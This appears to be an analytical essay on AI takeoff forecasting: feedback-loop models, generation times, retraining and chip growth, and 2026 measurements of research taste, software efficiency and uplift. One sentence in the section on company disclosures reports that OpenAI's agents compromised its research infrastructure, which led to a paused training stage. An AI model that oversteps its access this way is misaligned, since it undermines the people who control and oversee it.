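A takeoff model can allow for bottlenecks if it shows that they bind late enough for its forecast to hold. It should state the highest speedup its scarcest input allows and compare this with the speedup its forecast needs. *AI 2027* estimates that getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about 118 years of human work. If fixed computing limited the overall speedup to 15, this would take at least about eight years. If the limit were 250 and AI reached that speedup immediately, it would take about six months. Saying only that labour and computing are substitutes, or that r is above 1, doesn't distinguish between these cases.

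Evidence for the limit also has to cover large changes. A poll about losing 90% of one's chips can't show what happens when a company has a thousand times the labour, and data from 2014 to 2024 cover a period when AI did almost none of the research. AI companies could now test this directly by giving teams with the same number of equally capable AI agents very different amounts of computing, then comparing how much each team improves a training method. Repeating the test with a more capable model would show whether better research taste gets more out of the same chips. To be convincing, the test would have to include experiments large enough to matter for a company's best models, because it is disputed how much agents can learn from small ones.

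Newman wanted someone to list every task that goes into building a new model. Anthropic now has something close to this. According to Tadepalli, its staff have sorted the company's model research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic has published only overall shares, which don't show whether the remaining human work is shrinking in every category or becoming concentrated in a few that AI can't do. Newman suggested watching for the same difference. If AI speeds up a steadily wider range of tasks, at least modestly, bottlenecks are probably not holding back progress, but if it speeds up some tasks enormously while the others stay as slow as before, the forecast is too optimistic.

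## Training time and new hardware

A company can find a better training method in a week, but its AI researchers don't improve until it has trained a new model with that method, which takes about three months. The growth equation leaves out this wait, which makes fast takeoffs look too fast. Most versions of the equation also hold the number of chips fixed, although companies buy more every year and AI could help to make them. This makes slow takeoffs look too slow, so a model that leaves out both the wait and the new chips will give too wide a range.

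### The time around the loop

Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop its generation time, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the loop to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel back to the microphone. Those steps are too short to notice, but in AI research they can last months.

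Some loops are much shorter than others. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that supplies its instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, takes months. Replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements early unless the slow ones keep up, since a better scaffold can improve the same model's results only so far.

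In the growth equation, capability becomes infinite on a definite date when r is above 1. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. If cycles can't get shorter than a day, or even a second, only a finite number fit before any date, and each adds a finite improvement, so capability stays finite. He thinks there is very likely some minimum generation time.

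A minimum generation time doesn't rule out a short takeoff, because each generation can bring a bigger gain than the last. Suppose a company trains a new model every three months, and successive models are 2, 4 and 16 times as capable as their predecessors. Capability rises 128-fold in nine months even though the time between models stays the same. The shortest possible takeoff is the minimum generation time multiplied by the number of generations needed, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

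Ord finds it plausible that each cycle would instead improve AI by about the same proportion. Progress would then start with steady growth at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI made the cycles shorter. Once the cycles reached their minimum length, growth would be steady again at a much higher machine speed, until AI approached some limit and progress levelled off. A forecaster who fitted an equation to the accelerating phase and extended the curve would miss the point where the acceleration ended.

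To see how much the minimum matters, suppose the first cycle takes six months, each one is 10% shorter than the last, and every cycle brings the same proportional gain:

| Cycles needed | Months if cycles never shorten | Months with no minimum | Months with a one-month minimum | Months with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| 20 | 120 | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| 40 | 240 | 59 | 73 | 130 |

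With no minimum cycle length, infinitely many cycles fit into 60 months. With a three-month minimum, the cycles stop shortening after the seventh, 31 months in, and progress continues at twice its original speed. With a one-month minimum, they stop shortening after the 18th, 51 months in, and progress continues at six times its original speed.

Either minimum barely lengthens a takeoff of ten cycles because the loop speeds up so gradually. A loop that speeds up faster reaches the minimum sooner. If each cycle took half as long as the last, ten cycles would take 12 months with no minimum and 33 months with a three-month one. A minimum generation time therefore causes the most delay in takeoffs that would otherwise be fastest.

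### What retraining adds

Modellers have studied training more closely than any other part of the cycle. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from his very rough estimate that software efficiency must double five times before software progress goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing, which takes half as long if the work can be spread across the chips. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling were enough without retraining, retraining would raise the number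 to two, a proportionally much larger delay.

Davidson also simulated an explosion that begins suddenly, right after a company has spent 100 days training the first AI able to do all of the research. Software efficiency doubles about every month at the start, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. The company uses half of its chips to search for better methods and the other half to keep training the AI. After 60 days, each hour of training is four times as effective, but the AI's total effective training is only 1.6 times what it was at the start, because most of its training used the old methods. The table gives the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the equations. Superintelligence would arrive somewhat earlier.

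| Software doublings that double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the simulation, retraining doubles or triples the length of the explosion, while under the simpler argument it adds only 20%. The results differ because of when companies shorten their training runs. The simpler argument assumes that they do so gradually as research speeds up, so runs are already short when AI takes over the research. In the simulation, runs still take 100 days when research is fully automated. Davidson thought an explosion of under ten months was unlikely unless companies had already cut their runs to a month or less, or could improve AI a great deal without retraining it.

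There is a good economic reason to expect shorter runs. A company that delays a run can use better methods and chips, so beyond a certain length it would do better to wait and train for less time. Epoch AI puts this limit at 8.6 months, assuming that each year methods become about 3 times as efficient and a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing. The limit equals one year divided by the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35. If methods improved as much in one year as they now do in ten, the formula would give about one month. Davidson's 30-day runs therefore look more realistic than his 100-day ones, unless automation came very suddenly.

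Companies can also improve an AI without retraining it, such as by giving it better prompts and tools or finding cheaper ways to run it. Davidson thinks these gains could make a very fast takeoff possible, while Ord's argument about scaffolds suggests that they would soon run out. Neither has data on how large these gains could get.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a training run to the AI Futures Model. In earlier versions, the modeled company used each software improvement as soon as it found it. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. The researchers can now also estimate the effect of policies that limit the computing power available for AI development.

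Brendan Halstead applies a six-month minimum to a quarter of his simulations to allow for other steps that can't overlap. Real AI research has many more stages than the model does, and the group had missed one of them, retraining, until recently. The minimum is a mild correction. If 20% of the simulations finished in under six months without it, 15% would still do so with it. Six months is also only enough time for two consecutive training runs of the present length. If Halstead is right that there are unknown delays, they could easily be longer than that.

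### Takeoffs that seem never to end

A model that holds computing fixed underestimates progress in slow takeoffs. When r is below 1, progress in such a model slows towards a standstill. There may also be a limit to how efficient software can get. Davidson's best guess in his report for Open Philanthropy was that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that can automate 20% of them. If software could supply only a thousandfold gain, a company with a fixed number of chips would never get from 20% to full automation. If its computing doubled every year, it would make up the remaining factor of ten in a little over three years.

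The slowest takeoffs in the *AI 2027* forecast last beyond 2100. They would require a company to go more than 70 years without adding chips, which is hard to believe because the industry has never stopped adding them.

Growing computing helps even without a limit on software. If the chips a company adds raise its research effort at a steady rate g, software efficiency doesn't stall when r is below 1. In the growth equation it eventually improves at a steady rate of

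g/(β − m)

The median values that Lifland used for research taste in December 2025 show how large the effect can be. On those values, each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last if nothing else changes. If the first doubling takes six months, the times are:

| Doublings of research taste | Fixed chips | New chips double research effort every two years | New chips double research effort every year |
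|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 13 years | 5 years | 3.4 years |

Larger training runs would shorten these times further. New chips have more time to speed up a takeoff that would be slow with fixed chips, so growth in computing mainly removes the very long outcomes. METR's simple model similarly predicts that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035 if computing and automation follow existing trends, even without the superhuman research taste behind the fastest takeoffs.

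Lifland told AXRP that he expects companies' computing and staff to grow much more slowly in the 2030s, which gives his forecasts a longer tail. The start date therefore affects the length of the takeoff. When he changed the December model's settings so that Automated Coder arrived around the start of 2040, getting from there to superintelligence took a little over four years, compared with 2.7 years for settings with an earlier arrival. He thought slower growth in computing was probably the main reason. Kokotajlo was tempted by the opposite view, that a late takeoff would be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then. A large stock of chips does make research faster at the start, but slow growth adds little afterwards. Both effects matter less if takeoff starts soon, as Lifland and colleagues now expect.

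### AI that makes more chips

The AI Futures Model sets the growth of computing in advance, so AI can't speed it up. A superhuman AI researcher could design better chips for existing factories, help build more factories and eventually automate much of the economy that supplies them. Two older models include some of these effects. Davidson's 2023 simulation automates both hardware and software research. *GATE* (2025) also models hardware research, and makes it costly to expand chip production quickly, because real factories take time to build.

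This hardware loop also has a long generation time. Ord describes a simple version from Solomonoff's 1985 paper, in which AI does all the work behind the regular doubling of chip speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster chips run the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord objects that each past doubling has needed more labour and capital than the one before, and that there is a limit to how quickly a company can make a new generation of chips. Hardware automation could therefore have little effect on a takeoff that lasts six months, but it could matter a lot for one that would otherwise last ten years.

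Lifland thought in December 2025 that a year might be long enough for hardware automation to make a substantial difference. Accordingly, he raised the model's probability of a takeoff lasting under a year by only 4 percentage points, but raised the probability of one lasting between one and three years by 13 points.

Halstead's maximum takeoff length is ten years or unlimited in half of his runs, so half of the takeoffs that would have lasted more than five years still do. Yet he also wrote that accounting for hardware automation would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely". If 40% of runs lasted more than five years without the maximum, 20% would still do so with it, so his correction looks too weak by his own standard. But his two-year maximum looks aggressive. It implies a one-in-four chance that new hardware could complete any takeoff within two years, however badly software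 research had stalled. That would require a much shorter path from better chip designs to large numbers of working chips.

### What public data can show

Training length is the easiest of these quantities to find. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4 in 2023, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1 and 90 for Grok 3 in February 2025. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computing for training as GPT-4 in a slightly shorter run, so xAI got the increase from more and better chips. Epoch AI estimates, from 38 of the largest language models since 2020, that training time has grown 1.4 times a year. On that trend, a model of Grok 3's date would have taken about 180 days. Much of the growth came early, since GPT-3 took only 15 days in 2020, and large runs seem to have settled at around three months. The newest entry is from July 2025, so the list can't show whether companies have begun to shorten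 their runs as AI speeds up their research.

Three months is also probably not the shortest possible training time. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research computing at all three companies it studied, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A company could finish sooner by moving chips from experiments to training, though it would run fewer experiments.

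Much of the generation time also falls outside the final run. Researchers first have to find improvements worth including, and after the run the company trains the model further, tests it and releases it to its own researchers. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it, in which a model practises tasks with checkable answers. Davidson put the gap between major models at one to two years in early 2025. New ones now arrive every few months, but release dates are a poor substitute for reported generation times because a company can release several models based on the same pretraining run.

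Public data are less informative about chips. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, so a fixed budget buys twice as much about every 2.3 years. If research effort grew in proportion, that would be close to the middle case in the table of taste doublings. Actual computing grows faster because budgets have grown too, but research effort rises less than proportionally with computing. Price trends also describe chips that people designed and made mostly without AI's help, so they can support a forecast of ordinary growth in computing during a takeoff, but not an estimate of how much AI would speed up that growth. Halstead's maximum stands in for that estimate.

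## Where the numbers come from

Anyone can look up training times and chip prices. The inputs that matter most for the length of a takeoff are how well researchers choose experiments, how quickly software improves and how much AI helps people work. These are harder to observe, so forecasters have relied mainly on surveys, analogies and judgment. In 2026 researchers and AI companies published several direct measurements, some of which differ a good deal from the estimates forecasters had been using.

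### Research taste

The AI Futures Model needs two numbers for research taste: the gap between a top researcher and the median one, and the speed at which AI moves up the human scale.

Forecasters get the first number by asking AI researchers how far the best of them outperform the typical one, and then adjusting the answers. Lifland and Kokotajlo now use 4 and Halstead uses 4.35. Greenblatt's rough figure for the gap between the best and the median employee was 10, but it covers everything that makes someone better at using computing, so it isn't quite comparable. In the model, the strength of the loop through taste is proportional to the logarithm of this number. Replacing 4 with 10 would raise Lifland's r from about 0.91 to about 1.5, so the loop would clearly speed up instead of slowing down. Nobody has tested which figure is closer by giving median and top researchers the same problem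 and the same chips.

Forecasters used to estimate the second number by analogy. Suppose AI improved from the level of a median professional to that of the best in some field while its effective compute grew a hundredfold. On the model's scale, that improvement is 3.1 standard deviations, or about 1.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. If it had taken a thousandfold increase, the rate would be 1.0. The estimate depends on which fields the forecaster picks. Games are a doubtful guide to research, because a player soon learns who won, while the value of a research decision may not be clear for months.

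The evaluation that led Lifland to raise both numbers in August, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), came out in October. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 AI models on eight research tasks, which they keep secret so that no model can train on them. In a sample task that they published but did not use, the AI must choose the best training text for a small language model from a pool ten times larger than needed. The AI being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, so the tested AI's coding skill has little effect on the result. Each run gets 40 hours on a single chip.

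The two researchers, who work at P-Zero Research, also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts on each task. They used the best expert's attempt on each task as the baseline. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that an AI reached in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03.

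For a takeoff model, the rate of improvement matters more than the level. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is one doubling for every 4.6 points, compared with about 8 points under Kokotajlo's settings, which are the fastest in his group. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the AI Futures Model, the share of simulations in which taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

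If taste doubled every 4.6 points, Kokotajlo's r would rise from about 1.2 to about 2.1, and five doublings of research effort would take about 17 months instead of 24, assuming the first took six months. At the rate before December 2025, one doubling every 15.7 points, his r would be about 0.6 and the five doublings would take about seven years. So a single evaluation supports a fast takeoff or a slow one, depending on whether a trend that is barely a year old continues.

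The same evaluation gives a reason for doubt. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of the final results, regardless of how long they took, they found that AI had improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no significant break in the trend. Both trends could be right, because progress usually slows late in a run. An AI that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier, so a small gain in quality counts as a large gain in speed. The time-based measure is closer to what the AI Futures Model needs, since the model treats taste as a multiplier on the rate of experiments. But if a takeoff depends on finding better methods, not just finding the same ones sooner, the slower trend may be the better guide.

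TasteVal's tasks are also tidier than real research, since each has a reliable score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Both fell by roughly half, so messier conditions may lower the multiplier without changing its trend, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

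An AI labeled 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to show whether AI can invent.

TasteVal's largest gap is that it gives everyone the problem to solve. Choosing which problems are worth solving is a large part of taste, and Jaffe and Sherburn assume that AI improves at it equally fast. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, came closer to testing this. He gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose follow-up experiments and rank them before seeing any results. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first experiment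 each model wrote down. An AI that proposes many good experiments but can't tell which is best has to run more of them, which uses the computing that taste is supposed to save.

TASTE, Anthropic's benchmark of research judgment, scores AI by how often it agrees with experienced AI safety researchers about research proposals. It can show AI approaching human judgment but not passing it, since an AI with better judgment than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them. Takeoff models need measurements of judgment above the level of the best humans, which this kind of test can't provide.

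Even a perfect measurement of taste would not show whether progress sustains itself. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself only if research effort rises by about 15% for each point on the Epoch index. Cunningham's group had used reported uplift to estimate a rise of about 9%, which is too little. Adding better taste in experiments raises the estimate above the threshold for most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the estimate passes the threshold only in the upper half of the range, and never does once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The same rate of improvement in taste could therefore have much less effect at Automated Coder, when people still direct research, than later in the takeoff.

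### Software efficiency

Tadepalli gets his figure for the growth of software efficiency by combining four estimates, two of which come from training language models:

| What the researchers measured | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed | 3.2 times |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed performance, across 231 models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times |
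| Computing needed to reach a fixed score at classifying images | 2.5 times |
| Gains in training language models that do not depend on the size of the training run, 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 times |

On the logarithmic scale that the growth equation uses, the highest estimate is 13 times the lowest. The low figure comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Of that, a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs, leaving a factor of 2.6 for everything else.

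The right figure for a takeoff model depends on whether computing keeps growing during the takeoff. Part of the past gain came from companies making their training runs bigger, which increased the benefit of those changes. If a company's computing stays fixed, as it does in most models of an explosion through software alone, that source of gain could weaken and the low figure might be closer to the truth. The higher figures are probably the better guide if computing keeps growing.

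Estimates based on the cost of running models mix software progress with other changes. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. That fall includes the effects of cheaper chips, changes in what companies choose to charge, and extra training, such as using a large model to teach a small one. Using 10 to 100 times as much computing on training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run, and counting this as better software would overstate progress. The figure of 3.2 is meant to exclude the effect of hardware, but it is based on a small number of openly available models released over about a year and a half, and its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

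Tadepalli gives half the weight to the running-cost estimate, because his model concerns the cost of AI labour, and divides the rest equally among the three training estimates. Equal weights on all four would have put his efficiency returns at 0.92 instead of 1.07, below the threshold for acceleration. Leaving out the low training estimate and dividing its weight between the other two would give 1.24. Efficiency returns account for 45% of his uncertainty about an explosion, and their central value depends on weights he can defend but not test.

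To get from efficiency to r, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast research input has grown, which is no easier. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies since late 2022. If he also counted the computing used for experiments as an input, r would fall from 1.07 to 0.80. If he instead used the growth in research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, which is only about 23% a year, r would rise above 4. His staff figures also start in late 2022, while the running-cost estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

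Other published estimates of r are 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models. If the first doubling of research effort takes six months, five doublings take about 41 months at the lower value and 17 at the higher. Language models are the more relevant field, but their record of progress is shorter and noisier than that of chess programs.

### Uplift

Uplift helps determine how fast research moves when the takeoff begins, and so how long the first doubling takes. The two best-known kinds of evidence on uplift, Anthropic's staff survey and METR's controlled studies, give very different estimates.

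METR's method is more reliable in principle. In early 2025 it paid 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on their own projects, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. A larger follow-up in late 2025, with 57 developers, produced the figures of 1.04 to 1.2. But Tadepalli notes that METR itself considers the follow-up unreliable, because developers chose which tasks to submit and did not report their time accurately.

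Both problems will probably get worse. Developers who rely on AI have good reason to avoid an experiment that might take it away, or to withhold the tasks they would hate to do without it. Those are the tasks where AI helps most, so the experiment ends up measuring tasks where it helps less. Timing a task is also hard when a developer runs several agents at once and works on something else while they finish. Researchers could instead compare this year's AI with last year's. Developers might accept that more readily, and it would measure how uplift is changing, though not its level.

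Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic's staff estimated their coding uplift at 1.25, then at 4 seven months later. The speed gained from AI, which is uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Anthropic had just finished an unusually strong model, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly to give weight to colleagues' view that the growth is slower.

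He argues that exaggeration wouldn't affect the trend much unless it was getting worse. That holds if staff exaggerate the gain (the speedup minus one) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole speedup. If they overstated the speedup by a fifth in both surveys, the true figures would be 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain would have doubled nearly six times instead of three and a half. The growth rate is very sensitive to the first survey, when the gain was too small for anyone to judge well.

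A third approach is to ask people what they would give up to keep their AI tools. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a survey that asked research staff this about losing their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. This figure is far below Anthropic's 4, but it covers research as a whole, not just coding. It matches Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour.

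The answers also suggest that losing 30% of the computing power hurts about as much as losing 40% of the staff, so computing power seems to matter somewhat more than staff at present. Estimating how easily one can replace the other would require answers about much larger cuts.

METR estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic 1.7-fold, based on the company's overall pace rather than on individual tasks. It spent 11 weeks there comparing the recent pace with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and its 95% interval for the ratio of the two is 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, its contribution is between 1.4 and 2.4. This is the most useful kind of figure for a takeoff model because it already includes waiting for experiments and everything else that coding uplift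 leaves out. The 80% is the weak part because it is a guess about what would have happened without AI.

### What the companies publish

AI companies hold the data that would settle many of these questions. They began to publish some of it in 2026, but they choose which measures to publish. OpenAI has been more forthcoming than Anthropic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data of the same detail or quality as OpenAI's.

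The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mainly counts activity. For every day of human work in the research organisation, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days by mid-August and 5.7 by October. Models that treat AI as extra workers need an exchange rate between agent time and human time. These counts don't provide one, but combining them with the survey gives a rough estimate. If agents multiply a researcher's work by 1.7, then 5.7 days of agent work add about 0.7 of a human day, so a day of agent work is worth roughly an eighth of a day of human work. At the start of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a copy's day is worth about 30 days of human thinking.

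OpenAI also reports that researchers each ran more experiments in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It notes that its supply of computing power has grown a lot too. Without knowing how much computing power each experiment used, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from better use of computing power and how much came from having more of it.

The November figures are closer to something a forecasting model could use as an input. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded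 at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

Figures like these could help estimate the share of research tasks that AI can do, but they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The success rate overstates AI's share of all research if people delegate what they expect to work, and it understates AI's progress if they delegate harder tasks as AI improves. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks has changed. A modeller would also need to know how much staff time each kind of work takes, since a low success rate matters much more for work that fills half the week.

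Anthropic's main figure, which does use staff time, is that its model Claude led an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Infobae explains that "led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, and that none of the tasks ran without any human involvement. If that 26% took no human time and the rest went no faster, each person would get through only about 1.35 times as much work. METR's estimate for the whole company is higher, at about 1.7, so much of the gain probably comes from tasks that people still lead with AI's help. The 26% is therefore a poor measure of speed, but it may be a fair measure of how far automation has gone.

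OpenAI's data allow a rough check on Anthropic's figure. Agents at OpenAI succeed at slightly under half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is probably under four hours. In the METR sample that Tadepalli uses, tasks under four hours make up 26% of the working time, so his method would give AI at most about a quarter of the work. This agrees with Anthropic's figure. Some of the agreement must be luck, because the numbers come from two companies and a set of test tasks, but it suggests that the share is nearer a quarter than a half.

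The companies have little evidence about AI's research taste beyond interviews. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its newest models came from. They credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training still credited people with every idea. These interviews are probably the best public evidence on whether AI can choose research directions as well as experiments, but they rest on a few people's recollections of their own work and can't be turned into a rate.

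Companies could also report how fast their models are improving, which would test a forecast of acceleration directly. The Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% faster, a much smaller change than the near doubling METR found at Anthropic. The periods and methods differ, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

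OpenAI may also have data that would be more useful than any survey. In July its agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the company paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on the Astra model, and the chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, so total use hardly changed. OpenAI has so far published only how the chips moved. If it also published how the pace of research changed in those weeks, modellers could estimate how much progress depends on access to the best model, as opposed to chips in general.

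### What remains a judgment

Where no measurement exists, forecasters use their own impressions. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because of what AI Futures Project called the "impressiveness" of a new Anthropic model. That may have been sensible, but another forecaster couldn't repeat it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead also acknowledged in August that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the model's results while choosing, though Lifland did see the output of a simplified version before he set his uplift figures.

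In the table, an input counts as measured if someone observed it directly, inferred if someone calculated it from something related, and guessed if it rests on opinion or on a value from another field.

| Input | Status | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves at designing experiments | Measured | Jaffe and Sherburn: doubling every 3 months since December 2025 | Eight small, tidy tasks, and a slower trend in the quality of results |
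| How fast AI improves at choosing problems | Guessed | Assumed to match the rate for experiments | Kanke found little sign that AI ranks its own ideas well |
| Gap between top and median researchers | Guessed | Surveys and judgment, from 4 to 10 times | Nobody has tested people side by side |
| Growth in software efficiency | Inferred | Four estimates, from 1.1 to 3.2 times a year | Depends on weights and on whether chips keep growing |
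| Growth in research input | Inferred | Staff counts at leading companies | Leaves out experiment computing |
| Coding uplift | Inferred | Staff surveys and METR's trials, from 1.04 to 4 times | Self-report on one side, selective participation on the other |
| Overall speedup from AI | Inferred | METR at Anthropic, about 1.7 times | One company, and a guess about AI's share of the gain |
| Share of research AI can do | Inferred | Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's success rates | Companies choose the definitions and publish totals |
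| How easily AI labour replaces human labour or chips | Guessed | Values from general economic models | No estimate exists for AI research tasks |
| Length of training runs | Measured | Epoch AI's records, about three months | Newest entry is from July 2025 |
| Limit on software efficiency | Guessed | Comparisons with the human brain | Estimates differ by many orders of magnitude |

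## Testing a model before takeoff happens

Takeoff forecasters will get only one result, too late to use it, whereas weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day. Until then, people can test a takeoff model by checking whether it fits past data, how much its forecast changes when one input changes, whether its code matches the write-up, and whether its early predictions come true. Critics and forecasters have run all of these checks on the AI Futures Project's models, but mostly on the parts that forecast when takeoff starts.

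### Fitting the past

Data from before 2025 can help estimate β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, because people did the research and could be counted. The same data contain almost no information about m, the effect of better software on research effort, because AI did hardly any of the research. A model with m set to 0 would fit the years up to 2024 about as well as one with m set to 0.3, but their takeoff forecasts would be very different. Kwa gave much the same reason for not testing his METR model on earlier years.

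Comparing a takeoff model with past data may reveal little about takeoff itself, as Davidson's model shows. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's 2023 calculations gave a median date of 2043 for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. In 2025 John Crox published a report card on the model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Computing and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project found that with newer data the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those inputs probably made the original date too late by a decade or more. The feedback loop had barely begun to have an effect, so the comparison is no evidence about how Davidson modelled it.

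Models that fit the same data closely can make very different forecasts. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. In it, titotal fitted two curves to METR's record of AI time horizons, which then had 11 points. Each curve had three adjustable numbers and grew faster than an exponential, and they fitted the data almost equally well. On one curve the time horizon becomes infinite by 2030, while on the other it is a few months at that point.

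Early data can be too imprecise to distinguish takeoff models that make very different long-run predictions. Suppose the first doubling of research effort takes six months, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. The second doubling takes six months if b is 1, and 5.4 months if b is 0.9. Telling these cases apart after two doublings would require dating the doublings to within about 18 days, and no existing measure of research effort is that precise. Yet ten doublings take 60 months in the first case and 39 in the second.

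Past data can still rule out a bad feedback formula, because everyone agrees that AI did little for AI research in 2022. The *AI 2027* timelines model raised AI's uplift, the factor by which it speeds up research, by the same percentage for each unit of progress, from about 1.1 in 2025 to a much higher value at the superhuman coder. When titotal ran the formula backwards, uplift fell below 1, as if earlier AI had slowed researchers down. titotal calculated that the formula made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the model's forecasters had guessed that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. To match an uplift of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the formula would have needed an uplift of only 1.17 at the superhuman coder.

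### How far one guess can move the answer

Forecasters can also test which guesses affect a result most. Kwa did this for the AI Futures Model in his note for METR. One of the model's 33 parameters determines whether each doubling of AI's time horizon comes more easily than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter precisely, and he suggests using more direct measures, such as uplift.

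The AI Futures Project had seen the same weakness. In December 2025, Kokotajlo tested a plain exponential time-horizon trend in place of the accelerating one, and his date for Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. In August 2026 the group changed the model to rely mainly on coding uplift when estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be. The sensitivity test was therefore useful, and the group now has a better model of the start date.

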